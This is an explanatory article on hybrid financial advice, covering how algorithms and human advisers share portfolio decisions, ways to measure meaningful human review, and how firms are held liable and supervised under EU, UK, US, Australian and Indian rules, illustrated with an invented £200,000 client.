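# Who is responsible in hybrid financial advice: dividing liability and supervision between algorithm and human adviser

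## What is hybrid advice, and who does what in it?

Hybrid advice is investment advice in which an algorithm and a human adviser both contribute to the recommendation a client receives. It is a form of robo-advice, which is advice or portfolio management delivered wholly or partly by an automated system. Commercial robo-advice dates from around 2010. Otioma and MacNeil's *Robo Advisors as a Use Case of AI Systems* cites an estimate that $2 trillion is invested through robo-advice worldwide, still a small share of what asset managers hold in total.

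Automated and hybrid services have never been clearly distinct. IOSCO (2016), the international body of securities regulators, surveyed 17 jurisdictions. Eleven had firms that advised clients online with little or no human involvement, and eleven had firms that brought in a person at key points; some had both. Canada, Indonesia and Korea had only hybrid services. Canadian regulators had steered the first applicants toward the hybrid model, Korean rules at the time required it, and Indonesian firms seem to have chosen it.

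Hybrid advice involves up to five participants. The client supplies the information and the money. The algorithm turns the information into a proposed portfolio. The reviewing adviser checks, explains, changes or approves that proposal. The advisory firm is the authorised business that has the legal relationship with the client. The supplier is the company that builds or licenses the algorithm, if the firm has not built its own. All of these participants except the algorithm can owe duties to others. As Otioma and MacNeil point out, regulators authorise only legal persons, so responsibility for an automated system rests with the person or firm behind it.

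### From questionnaire to rebalancing

Most services follow a similar sequence. The table shows who can act at each step, though a firm may not use all of these powers.

| Step | Client | Algorithm | Reviewing adviser | Advisory firm | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Answers | Checks for gaps and contradictions | Contacts the client about doubtful answers | Chooses the questions | May write the software |
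| Risk score | Can correct the answers | Calculates the score | Compares the score with the answers | Adopts the scoring rule | May design the scoring rule |
| Mapping to a model portfolio | No part | Matches the score to a portfolio | Can pick another portfolio | Adopts the portfolios and the mapping | May build the mapping |
| Human review | Can ask questions | Can flag unusual cases | Approves, changes or rejects | Decides how much time and staff to give it | No part |
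| Consent | Agrees or declines | No part | Explains the proposal | Sets the terms | No part |
| Execution | No part | Calculates the orders | Seldom involved | Instructs the broker or custodian | May maintain the software |
| Rebalancing | Reports changes in circumstances | Detects drift and calculates trades | Reviews changed profiles | Sets the target and the timing | May maintain the software |

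The questionnaire asks about goals, time horizon and willingness to take risk. The Canadian Securities Administrators, who coordinate the country's provincial regulators, described a good one in *Guidance for Portfolio Managers Regarding Online Advice* (2015). It uses questions about behaviour to gauge risk tolerance and does not let the client skip a question. It also detects contradictions, such as a low tolerance for risk combined with a wish for maximum growth, and either stops the client from continuing until the conflict is resolved or prompts the adviser to call.

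The answers then become a risk score. BMO SmartFolio is an online service from a subsidiary of the Bank of Montreal. According to BMO Nesbitt Burns' *Relationship Disclosure*, the firm rates each SmartFolio client twice on a five-level scale from "limited" to "high": once for risk tolerance (how much risk the client is willing to take) and once for risk capacity (how much loss the client's circumstances allow). The lower rating becomes the risk profile, so a client with medium tolerance and low capacity has a low profile.

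The next step maps the score to a model portfolio, a ready-made mix of assets that the firm offers to everyone with a similar profile. This step contains the core allocation decision, which is how to split the money among asset classes such as shares and bonds. According to *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025), firms commonly build their portfolios with modern portfolio theory, which is used to find the highest expected return at a given level of risk. The mapping can be as simple as a lookup table. BMO Nesbitt Burns lists five portfolios, with equity targets of 9.99%, 32.1%, 57.5%, 76.3% and 94%. A mistake of one row in such a table would shift the equity holding of every client with the same score by roughly 18 to 25 percentage points.

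Hybrid advice differs from full automation in that it includes human review. In the Canadian model, a registered adviser checks that the investor profile matches the information the client gave, and then that the proposed portfolio is suitable. Elsewhere, a person may be involved only at the end. IOSCO found services in France and the Netherlands where an automated process finished with a conversation by telephone or over a social network.

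When the firm only advises, the client accepts or declines each recommendation, but when the firm has discretion, the client consents once and the firm trades from then on. For example, the *Discretionary Management Agreement for Managed Accounts* (2025) of the Canadian company Wealthsimple allows the company to make and carry out investment decisions without asking the client before each transaction, as long as they fit the client's profile. Such a client has one real chance to object to the allocation, at the start, and probably doesn't know enough to use it.

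Execution is mostly clerical. The firm instructs a broker or custodian (a company that holds the assets on the client's behalf) to buy the funds in the model portfolio.

As prices move, the portfolio drifts from its target, and the system rebalances it by trading. The target is the model portfolio that the adviser approved, so if the adviser was wrong to approve it, rebalancing returns the client to the wrong portfolio. A later review may or may not catch the mistake. BMO Nesbitt Burns reviews client information and suitability at least once a year and when it learns of a relevant change in the client's circumstances or in a security, but a large market move would not generally trigger a review. The CSA expects the system to prompt clients for updates at least annually and an adviser to review every change.

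### Four arrangements

The human adviser can do a great deal in these seven steps or almost nothing. Four arrangements cover most of the market.

In a fully automated service with a helpdesk, people answer questions about the app or the account but give no advice. Wealthify, a British platform, is close to this. Otioma and MacNeil report that its clients can reach customer support, while the company states that it does not offer financial advice and points people who want it to independent advisers. Otioma and MacNeil still class Wealthify as a hybrid because in-house experts manage the portfolios. Wealthfront, an American company, gives a better sense of scale. Lambe (2026), in *Wealthfront Adds $532 Million in September Net Deposits*, reports $100.5 billion on its platform at the end of September 2026. Much of that is cash. When the total was $96.6 billion earlier in the year, only $51.7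 billion was in investment advisory accounts, according to TradeInformer's *Wealthfront posts record $96.6 billion in platform assets as revenue rises 7%*.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority told IOSCO that a person who gives advice needs individual registration, but helpdesk staff who only walk customers through the online form or answer factual questions do not.

Some automated portfolios come with a human adviser on call, usually for clients with more money. Malavika (2017) reported in *Robo providers moving to hybrid* that two American firms had introduced human advisers, Betterment for investors with more than $100,000 and Schwab for those with at least $25,000. Wealthsimple, a current example, sorts clients into three tiers, and Wealth Professional lists access to financial advisers among the benefits of the higher ones. Wealthsimple (2026) reported C$169.2 billion in assets and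 3.8 million clients for the third quarter of 2026 across the whole company, not just its managed portfolios. An adviser on call can help clients who call, but a client who doesn't know that anything is wrong has no reason to call.

When an adviser must approve each proposal, the check does not depend on the client asking for it. At BMO SmartFolio, for example, an adviser assesses the client's information, decides whether the service is appropriate and selects the portfolio. The adviser need not contact every client, as the CSA accepted two versions of this arrangement. In most firms an adviser always spoke or wrote to the client before the information-gathering was complete. In the others an adviser made contact only if the answers raised a question. The regulators asked those firms to show that they could identify such cases reliably, and said they might restrict them to simple products,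 such as low-cost mutual funds and exchange-traded funds without borrowing. The adviser remained responsible for suitability in both versions. The same guidance applies to Wealthsimple, which is also a Canadian portfolio manager, so an adviser there is responsible for suitability, and clients can also call on advisers for help.

The last arrangement looks from outside like traditional advice. An adviser meets the client, runs the client's details through a tool licensed from a separate company, and comes back with a recommendation. The client never sees the software and may not know it exists, and the adviser may know little about how the tool produces its results. IOSCO found that some Canadian online advisers offered their platforms to traditional advisers, and regulators in the UK and the US reported growth among outside vendors of automated advice.

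When IOSCO asked, no regulator could give a total for client assets at firms with automated advice tools, and there were no good figures for each arrangement. Most regulators did not require an authorised firm to tell them when it began to automate its advice; Canada was the exception. Regulators can most easily miss a licensed tool used in a back office.

A service can be automated without being advice. Wealthsimple also sells a product that trades automatically to keep an account at targets the client has set. Wealthsimple's *automated investing disclosure* states that the client makes all the investment decisions and that the company does not assess suitability. Such services are not hybrid advice. Within hybrid advice, the name of an arrangement does not reliably show how much the algorithm decides, because an adviser who can change any proposal may in practice never do so.

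### Suitability, fiduciary duty, liability and supervision

Suitability is the requirement that a recommendation fit the client's objectives, finances, knowledge and capacity for loss. In the European Union, it comes from MiFID II, the directive governing investment firms, which requires advisers to gather the necessary information before recommending anything. The duty continues after the first recommendation. In Canada, firms reassess suitability before significant transactions, at regular intervals, and after events such as marriage or retirement, according to *An investor's guide to understanding investment suitability* from OBSI, the country's ombudsman for banking and investment complaints.

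A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. It goes further than suitability, because a portfolio can suit the client and still serve the firm. SmartFolio currently invests only in funds that an affiliate of the same bank manages, and BMO Nesbitt Burns tells clients that this may be a conflict of interest. Under a duty of loyalty, it also matters why the firm chose those funds over a rival's. American online advisers owe fiduciary duties under the Investment Advisers Act, as staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission reminded them in guidance that McCarthy Tétrault's *Online Advisors* summarises.

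Many of these duties are technology-neutral, meaning they are the same whether a human or a machine performs the task. The CSA has said that there is no exemption for online advice.

Liability means having to pay for a client's loss, while supervision means that a regulator checks how the firm works, whether or not anyone has lost money. A regulator can object to a badly designed questionnaire before any client has filled it in, when no compensation is due. A client can also lose heavily and have no claim, because markets can fall even when the advice was good. Wealthsimple, for example, accepts liability for losses that result from its own failure to take proper care, but does not guarantee results. At least in Canada, passing a regulator's inspection is no defence. The CSA examines a firm's questionnaire, investor profiles and model portfolios before launch, and states that this review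 "in no way diminishes" the firm's continuing responsibilities. Who pays the client depends on each country's liability rules.

### An invented example: the £200,000 client

The following client and firm are invented, and the numbers are round so that the arithmetic stays visible.

A client has £200,000 and needs the money in four years. The client answers the questionnaire honestly, and the algorithm calculates the right risk score. The suitable portfolio for that score is 40% shares and 60% bonds, but a fault in the mapping from scores to portfolios causes the system to propose 80% shares and 20% bonds. The reviewing adviser looks at the proposal briefly and approves it. The client consents, and the firm buys the funds.

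Shares then fall by 25% while bonds stay flat. The client held £160,000 in shares and loses £40,000. In the suitable portfolio the client would have held £80,000 in shares and lost £20,000. The avoidable loss is the difference, £20,000. The other £20,000 is ordinary market loss, which the client would have suffered with perfect advice. (The sums leave out fees, tax and any trading during the fall.)

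Rebalancing does not help. After the fall the client has £120,000 in shares and £40,000 in bonds, so shares make up 75% of the portfolio. This is below the system's 80% target, so it buys another £8,000 of shares.

The same fault affects 200 of the firm's 10,000 clients. If their cases are all alike, the avoidable loss is 200 × £20,000, or £4 million. No single client's file would show this total. Because 2% of clients are affected, an adviser who reviewed 50 files picked at random would come across one affected client on average.

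## How can one tell how much the algorithm decides?

The adviser in the invented example could have rejected the 80% portfolio but approved it after a brief look. The adviser formally made the decision, but the split of the client's money in practice came from a faulty table. Researchers have devised several scales for describing how people and machines share a decision, but most describe how the work is meant to be done, which can be quite different from how people actually do it.

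The best-known early scale is Sheridan and Verplank's. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that they devised its ten levels of automation for people operating underwater equipment from a distance. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts on its own. The middle levels are the most relevant to advice. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves, and at level 6 it carries it out unless the human objects in time.

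A single score for automation does not show which parts of a task are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 to score four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An advice tool might score high on analysis because it calculates the risk profile without human help, but low on execution because a person places the orders.

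### Automation and delegation

Rühr, Streich and colleagues applied this step-by-step approach to robo-advice in their 2019 paper *A Classification of Decision Automation and Delegation in Digital Investment Management Systems*. They also separated automation from delegation, which a single scale combines. Automation describes whether a human, an algorithm or both do the work on the provider's side. Delegation describes whether the client gives up none, part or all of the decision. "Human" here always means the provider's staff, and the client's involvement counts only under delegation.

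Combining three levels of delegation with three levels of automation gives seven categories, not nine, because a client who delegates nothing is managing alone whatever tools the provider has. The first category is self-management. If the client delegates part of the decision, the service is human advice, hybrid advice or algorithmic advice. If the client delegates all of it, the service is delegation to a human, to a hybrid system or to an algorithm. "Hybrid advice" in this classification is narrower than the usual meaning, because a client who gives a hybrid firm full discretion falls under delegation to a hybrid system.

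To see which combinations existed, the researchers began with 62 providers and dropped 32 that served professionals, made no investment decisions or were inactive. Half of the remaining 30 were American. Two of the researchers went through the websites using the profile of a representative investor, and contacted the companies when information was missing. When they coded ten of the services twice, the results matched in 91% of cases.

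They scored four steps. They left out the execution of trades because they found no important decisions there.

| Step | Staff do it | Staff and algorithm share it | Algorithm does it | Provider does not offer it | Client delegates it fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the risk profile | 7% | 3% | 83% | 7% | 26% |
| Choosing which funds are available | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Building the proposed portfolio | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
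| Rebalancing | 0% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 63% |

An algorithm built the portfolio in all 30 services, including the core allocation decision. Staff shared the work mainly in rebalancing, where they reviewed trades the algorithm suggested. But staff also chose the funds in 80% of services, so most of the algorithms were selecting from a list made by people. The sample came from earlier studies of robo-advisers and a database of start-ups, so it is weak evidence about traditional advisers who use a licensed tool.

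Rühr and colleagues then grouped the services into five types. A "portfolio allocator" (10% of the sample) proposes a portfolio and leaves the client to buy and maintain it. An "investment advisor" lets the client adjust the risk profile and the portfolio, and asks for confirmation before rebalancing. In the most common type, the "guided delegate" (53%), the client can adjust the risk profile and the system handles everything after that. In the last two types, the client does not take part in any decisions. These two differ mainly in whether staff or an algorithm chooses the available funds.

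The step-by-step scores show where a check would be needed. An error in the risk profile carries through to the portfolio and every later trade, and an adviser who compares the portfolio only with the risk score will miss it. Rühr and colleagues cite earlier research in which robo-advisers used fewer than two-thirds of their questions to calculate the profile.

However, the taxonomy classifies services by their design, so a service would count as hybrid whether its adviser rewrites half of the algorithm's proposals or has never changed one.

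### Five roles for the human

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, based their scale on what is left for the human to do, which they divided into five roles. (This is not the Feng who wrote on robo-advisers and portfolio theory.) AI agents are software systems that use AI models to take actions, and the paper defines an agent's autonomy by how far its developers designed it to work without the user. Mills (2026) adopted the five roles in July 2026 in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review commissioned by the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

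| Level | Human's role | Original definition | Short description in the FCA review | Example in the FCA review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User plans and directs; agent helps on demand | Human uses AI as a tool | Adviser has AI draft a suitability letter |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; user can edit the agent's work or take over | Human and AI work together | Customer and chatbot build a savings plan |
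| 3 | Consultant | Agent leads and asks for feedback and preferences | AI recommends, human decides | AI compares products across the market; adviser directs and signs off |
| 4 | Approver | Agent contacts the user only for obstacles and consequential actions | AI prepares, human authorises | AI agent switches savings accounts; customer authorises each step |
| 5 | Observer | Agent makes every decision; user can watch or switch it off | AI acts within boundaries, human monitors | AI agent manages balances and bills; customer monitors |

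Most hybrid advice falls between levels 3 and 4. The adviser at BMO SmartFolio assesses the client's information and selects the portfolio, which fits "AI recommends, human decides". The adviser in the invented example received a finished proposal and let it through, which fits "AI prepares, human authorises". These two advisers could work at the same firm, with the same software and job description. The difference matters in practice because Mills found that several UK rules become harder to apply around level 4.

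Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two levels with a user who wants a research report. A level 3 agent may ask what the report should achieve, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. In financial advice, the corresponding question is whether the adviser contributes anything before the portfolio exists. An adviser who phones the client about a doubtful answer and corrects it has shaped the result, while one who first sees the case as a finished portfolio with an "approve" button is an approver. Feng and colleagues list how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for level 4.

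Mills describes level 3 in two conflicting ways. In the executive summary and in a table of uses within firms, the AI recommends and the human decides. In the chapter that introduces the scale, the AI leads and the human "gives guidance". The second version is closer to the original, which gives the consultant much less power than deciding would. The consultant can comment and ask for changes but can't freely edit the agent's work and may be unable to take it over.

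The word "consultant" may cause the confusion, because a consultant normally advises the person who decides, which makes it easy to read the AI as the consultant. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out another scale with a level called "AI as a consultant", at which the AI contributes only when a human calls on it. A firm that reports its service as "level 3" could mean any of these things, so a supervisor would have to ask who can change the portfolio.

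The person whose role the scale describes also varies. In the examples from Mills, an adviser signs off at level 3 and a customer authorises at level 4. Hybrid advice involves both, so it needs one rating for the adviser and another for the client. A client who has given the firm discretion is close to an observer, while the adviser on the same account may be a consultant or an approver.

Simple software can still have a high level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, and note that a fairly limited agent can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. Even a five-row lookup table can determine the whole allocation. Adding AI also need not change the human's role. Mills gives the example of a loan assessment that was already automatic, where adding AI leaves people with no less to do than before.

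Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure autonomy. A tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester adds simple approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The least human help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. For an advice tool, this would show how much human help the tool needs to produce suitable portfolios, though a firm's advisers may give it much less.

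### The SCHUFA test

Applying European data protection law requires a closer look at what happens in practice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might hope to avoid this rule by having a person, or another company, take the last step.

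The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

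Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the Court relied on the German court's finding that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when it was too low. The score itself was therefore an automated decision. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

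The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would escape Article 22 and would not have to explain its score. The lender could not explain it either, because it generally doesn't have the information.

Much of this reasoning applies to advice. The Court looked at whether the outcome followed the score, and an adviser who can change any proposal but accepts nearly all of them is in a similar position to the lender. The roles also match when an advisory firm licenses its tool, because the supplier calculates the result and the firm acts on it but may not be able to explain it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* describes the judgment as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. The argument about a gap is weaker if the firm built the algorithm itself, because the same company then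 holds the information and makes the decision.

But unlike a borrower who is refused a loan, a client who receives a recommendation can decline it. The two situations are more alike if the firm has discretion and trades without asking the client. The Court did not consider whether a portfolio affects someone as much as a refused loan, but it plausibly does if the client needs the £200,000 in four years and the portfolio is wrong for that purpose. A supplier that only licenses software and never handles client data may fall outside the ruling.

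Article 22 also lets a firm use solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the client, if the law authorises them, or if the client explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the client ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. So the judgment does not prohibit automated advice. It also does not settle whether the advice was suitable or who pays for a loss, since it concerns only personal data.

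The Court set no percentage for drawing "strongly" on a score, and a commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis website, raises the question of what the term means in practice. The only guide in the facts is the phrase "almost all cases". It is hard to tell how a court would treat an adviser who changes one proposal in ten.

Later EU case law has strengthened the client's position where Article 22 applies. In February 2025, the Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data.

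SCHUFA does not bind UK courts, because the judgment came after the UK had left the EU, but they may take it into account. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and applying this test includes considering how far the decision resulted from profiling. The Act permits most such decisions if the firm provides safeguards, but sets tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. A UK firm that wants to show that its advice is not solely automated therefore needs better evidence of meaningful review than an adviser's name in the approval box.

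### Measuring what advisers do

Mills warns that firms that state a person is "in the loop" will also have to be clear about what that person is expected to do, what information they receive and when they can intervene. A firm or a supervisor could check this in several ways.

The easiest way to tell is to check who can change the allocation. The software's permissions show whether an adviser can choose any portfolio or only one adjacent to the algorithm's proposal. They also show whether changing the proposal requires a written reason or second signature that approving it does not, and what happens if nobody acts. If the proposal goes ahead by default, the adviser has only a veto. Permissions show only the most influence an adviser can have, and the actual influence may be smaller.

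The time spent per case can show that a review was too short to be real. An adviser who clears 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which is barely enough to read the questionnaire. Long times are much weaker evidence of a real review, since a file can stay open while the adviser is at lunch. Comparing easy cases with hard ones is more informative. If an adviser spends no longer on a client with contradictory answers than on a simple case, the adviser probably isn't reading the answers.

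The override rate is the share of proposals that reviewers change or reject. It is cheap to collect and easy to misread. Suppose that *p* is the share of proposals that are faulty, *c* is the share of faulty proposals that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of sound proposals that they change anyway. Then:

override rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The firm knows the override rate but none of the three numbers behind it. In the invented example, 200 of 10,000 clients receive a faulty proposal. The override rate is 2% if reviewers catch all 200 and change nothing else, but it is also 2% if they catch only 20 and change 180 sound proposals for no good reason. In the second case, they let through 180 faulty portfolios, with an avoidable loss of £3.6 million if shares fall as in the example. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because the algorithm may be excellent or nobody may be checking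 it.

The override rate misses some human influence. An adviser who dislikes a proposal can adjust the client's answers and rerun the tool until it produces the preferred portfolio. The record then shows an accepted proposal, although the adviser in effect chose the allocation. To detect this, the firm has to log every run, not just the last. A high override rate isn't necessarily good, since an adviser may be replacing sound proposals with products that pay the firm more.

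In SCHUFA, lenders nearly always followed a low score, and that was enough to show that the score had a determining role. Such evidence shows how closely decisions match the algorithm's output, but not whether anyone checked that output. It also does not prove influence, because a careful adviser could reach the same answers independently. A firm could test for influence by asking advisers to record their own allocation for a sample of clients before they see the algorithm's. If these first choices often differ from the algorithm's proposals but the final choices almost never do, the algorithm is changing the advisers' decisions.

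A seeded-error test measures *c* directly. The firm puts recommendations it knows are faulty into a reviewer's queue, such as an 80% share portfolio for a client who should have 40%, and counts how many the reviewer catches. The firm has to remove the faulty recommendations before anyone acts on them.

If a reviewer misses 5% of errors, the chance of catching any one error is 0.95, and the chance of catching 59 in a row is 0.95^59, or about 0.048. A reviewer who misses 5% or more would therefore pass a test of 59 errors less than 5% of the time, so a perfect score gives about 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Fifty-eight errors would be just too few, because the chance of catching them all is 0.051. To show a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence, the firm would need 299 errors.

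If a reviewer misses one of 59 errors, the firm can conclude only that the reviewer's miss rate is probably below about 8%. A firm that wants to allow for one miss and still show a rate below 5% has to plan for 93 errors from the start. Pooling the results of several reviewers also hides differences between them. If ten advisers see about six errors each, an adviser who misses one error in five still has a 26% chance of catching all six.

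The value of the test depends on how hard its errors are to spot. Catching 59 obvious errors, such as an 80% portfolio for a cautious client, is no evidence that the reviewer would notice a mistake of one row in the table. The errors also have to be rare, or reviewers will realise they are being tested and pay more attention than usual. If the firm keeps errors to 2% of the queue, 59 errors need 2,950 cases, which is about 12 weeks' work for an adviser who reviews 50 a day.

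The firm also has to include proposals it knows to be sound, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error. These proposals provide an estimate of *f*. With *c*, *f* and the override rate, the firm can work out *p*, the algorithm's own fault rate. For example, if reviewers catch 95% of faulty proposals, wrongly change 0.5% of sound ones and have an override rate of 2%, then about 1.6% of the algorithm's proposals are faulty. This holds only if reviewers catch real faults about as often as they catch seeded ones.

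## Who answers to the client when hybrid advice causes a loss?

The advisory firm answers to the client. In the EU, the UK, the US and Australia, the firm's responsibility is the same whether the algorithm made a tenth of the decision or all of it, and India has a similar rule for advisers who use AI. The client in the invented example therefore does not need to find out whether the 80% portfolio came from the adviser or the faulty table, but still has to prove the claim against the firm.

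### Article 54(1)

Article 54(1) of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), which fills in the details of MiFID II, covers advice and portfolio management provided "in whole or in part through an automated or semi-automated system". The firm providing the service must assess suitability, and its responsibility "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system".

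The words "in part" cover hybrid advice, even if the algorithm only calculates the risk score. Because the firm's responsibility cannot be reduced, none of it passes to the supplier, however much of the advice is automated. The firm may be able to recover money from the supplier later, but the client doesn't have to wait for that.

*Section 3 Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, the UK's copy of these provisions, also requires the firm to make sure its assessment tools are fit for purpose and to identify and mitigate their limitations. The firm must give a retail client a report on how the recommendation fits the investment term and the client's capacity for loss. It may rely on what the client says unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete.

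Article 54(1) does not by itself entitle the client to compensation. In *Genil 48* (2013), a case under the directive that preceded MiFID II, the CJEU left the contractual consequences of a firm's breach of its assessment duty to each member state, as long as national law gives effective protection. Clients in Spain and Germany can therefore rely on the same duty but have different remedies.

EU negotiators agreed on the Retail Investment Strategy, a package of amendments to MiFID II and related laws, on 18 December 2025. Final votes were due in the last quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Call for advice on RIS to ESMA* (2026). In November 2026, the European Parliament unexpectedly voted against the new investor protection rules, as dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) reported. Article 54(1) therefore remains unchanged.

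The package would probably not have changed it anyway. ABBL, Luxembourg's bankers' association, describes a recital confirming that firms may give advice in person or online, with detailed rules to follow. A&O Shearman's *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement* describes a bigger change for robo-advice. Advisers would no longer have had to assess a client's knowledge and experience before recommending diversified, non-complex, cost-efficient products, the kind robo-advisers mostly sell. This would not have helped the firm in the example, because its mistake was about risk.

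The UK kept Article 54 when it left the EU but has been moving such provisions into the FCA's Handbook. The neighbouring Article 55 is now blank in *Chapter III Operating conditions for investment firms*. A UK client would rely on the suitability rules in the Handbook.

### The United States, Australia and India

American law makes the firm responsible through its fiduciary duty. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court read the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as treating advisers as fiduciaries. The adviser is usually a company, and it owes the duty whatever software it uses. But the Act is more useful to the regulator than to the client. The Court held in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that a client can use the Act to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and get back what they paid under it, but not to claim damages. A client who wants compensation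 for an investment loss generally has to bring the claim under state law, often in arbitration because the firm's contract requires it.

Under Australia's Corporations Act, whoever offers personal advice through a computer program counts as the provider of that advice and must act in the client's best interests. If a human representative gives the advice, the licensed firm is responsible to the client for the representative's conduct. A hybrid firm can therefore be liable whether the advice came from the program or the representative.

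Under rules that India's securities regulator amended in December 2024, investment advisers who use AI tools are solely responsible for advice based on the tools' output, regardless of the scale of use, and must tell clients the extent of that use. This resembles the EU rule but may be narrower, because a five-row lookup table is an automated system but may not be an AI tool.

### Senior managers and "reasonable steps"

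The UK also makes individual managers accountable to the regulator. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named individuals are accountable for defined areas of the business and must be able to show that they took reasonable steps (Finn, Stringer and Nakvi, *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*).

To act against a manager under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. But a manager who kept no records will find it hard to rebut the last point.

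Suppose the firm's head of advice approved the launch after watching the supplier's demonstration, and nobody compared the live mapping table with the approved one. The comparison would have taken minutes, so omitting it looks like a failure to take reasonable steps. Now suppose the head of advice ordered the comparison and the table passed, but an unannounced software update corrupted it a week later. The head of advice may have a good defence, but the firm still has to answer to the client.

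The regime does not compensate the client, since any fine goes to the Treasury. It can still help clients by giving a particular person a reason to check the mapping table before launch, but only if the firm has decided who that person is. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the regime prescribes no senior manager responsibility for AI, so firms have to assign it themselves. A firm with separate heads of advice, technology and risk could easily leave none of them responsible for the table.

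According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand the AI they are accountable for. Some in the industry have argued that holding managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand is unduly burdensome. This objection is weak for a lookup table, which a manager can read in full, but more serious for a large model whose own developers cannot fully explain its results. A manager can still have staff test such a model on sample clients whose suitable portfolios are already known.

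The Mills Review did not lead to a new regime. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the rules for senior managers to stay unchanged, with some clarification for autonomous AI, while Freshfields (2026) notes that the review predicts growing pressure on them. A bill described in Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) would let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval first, which would leave more of the vetting to the firm.

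### The FCA's statement of 24 November 2026

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the regulator's position on AI agents and is addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Its main message for regulated firms is that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). This applies whether the firm built or bought the system, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA also expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls would manage those risks, including under stress.

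The statement applies existing rules and does not create a new kind of liability. It is about agents, which can start transactions or move money, but it is based on duties that apply to every regulated firm. A firm that uses an ordinary mapping table should therefore not expect more lenient treatment.

Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that firms have to establish how clients authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have delegated. In separate guidance for consumers, the FCA describes two ways to grant authority: approving each transaction, or letting the agent act within preset limits. The firm would still have to show that its recommendation suited a client who chose preset limits. It might argue that the client had agreed to the trade, but agreeing to let a system trade does not mean agreeing to an unsuitable portfolio.

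A technology company can itself become the responsible firm. Stan (2026) reported in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the FCA warned that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. Albu lists financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation. This matters to clients because the UK's ombudsman and compensation scheme mostly cover authorised firms.

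The FCA published more general guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October and updated it on 1 December. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes examples of good and poor practice in three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The lawyer David Rundle argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported on 30 November that the FCA wants clear limits on AI agents to protect consumers. None of this replaces the suitability rules, which a client would rely on in a claim.

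### The £200,000 client's claim

If the firm in the example is British, the client has to establish a duty, a breach of that duty, and a loss caused by the breach.

The firm took the client on, so it owes suitable advice under the FCA's rules and reasonable care under the law of negligence. Section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act lets a private person sue over losses caused by a breach of many FCA rules, including the suitability rules. It does not let them sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm.

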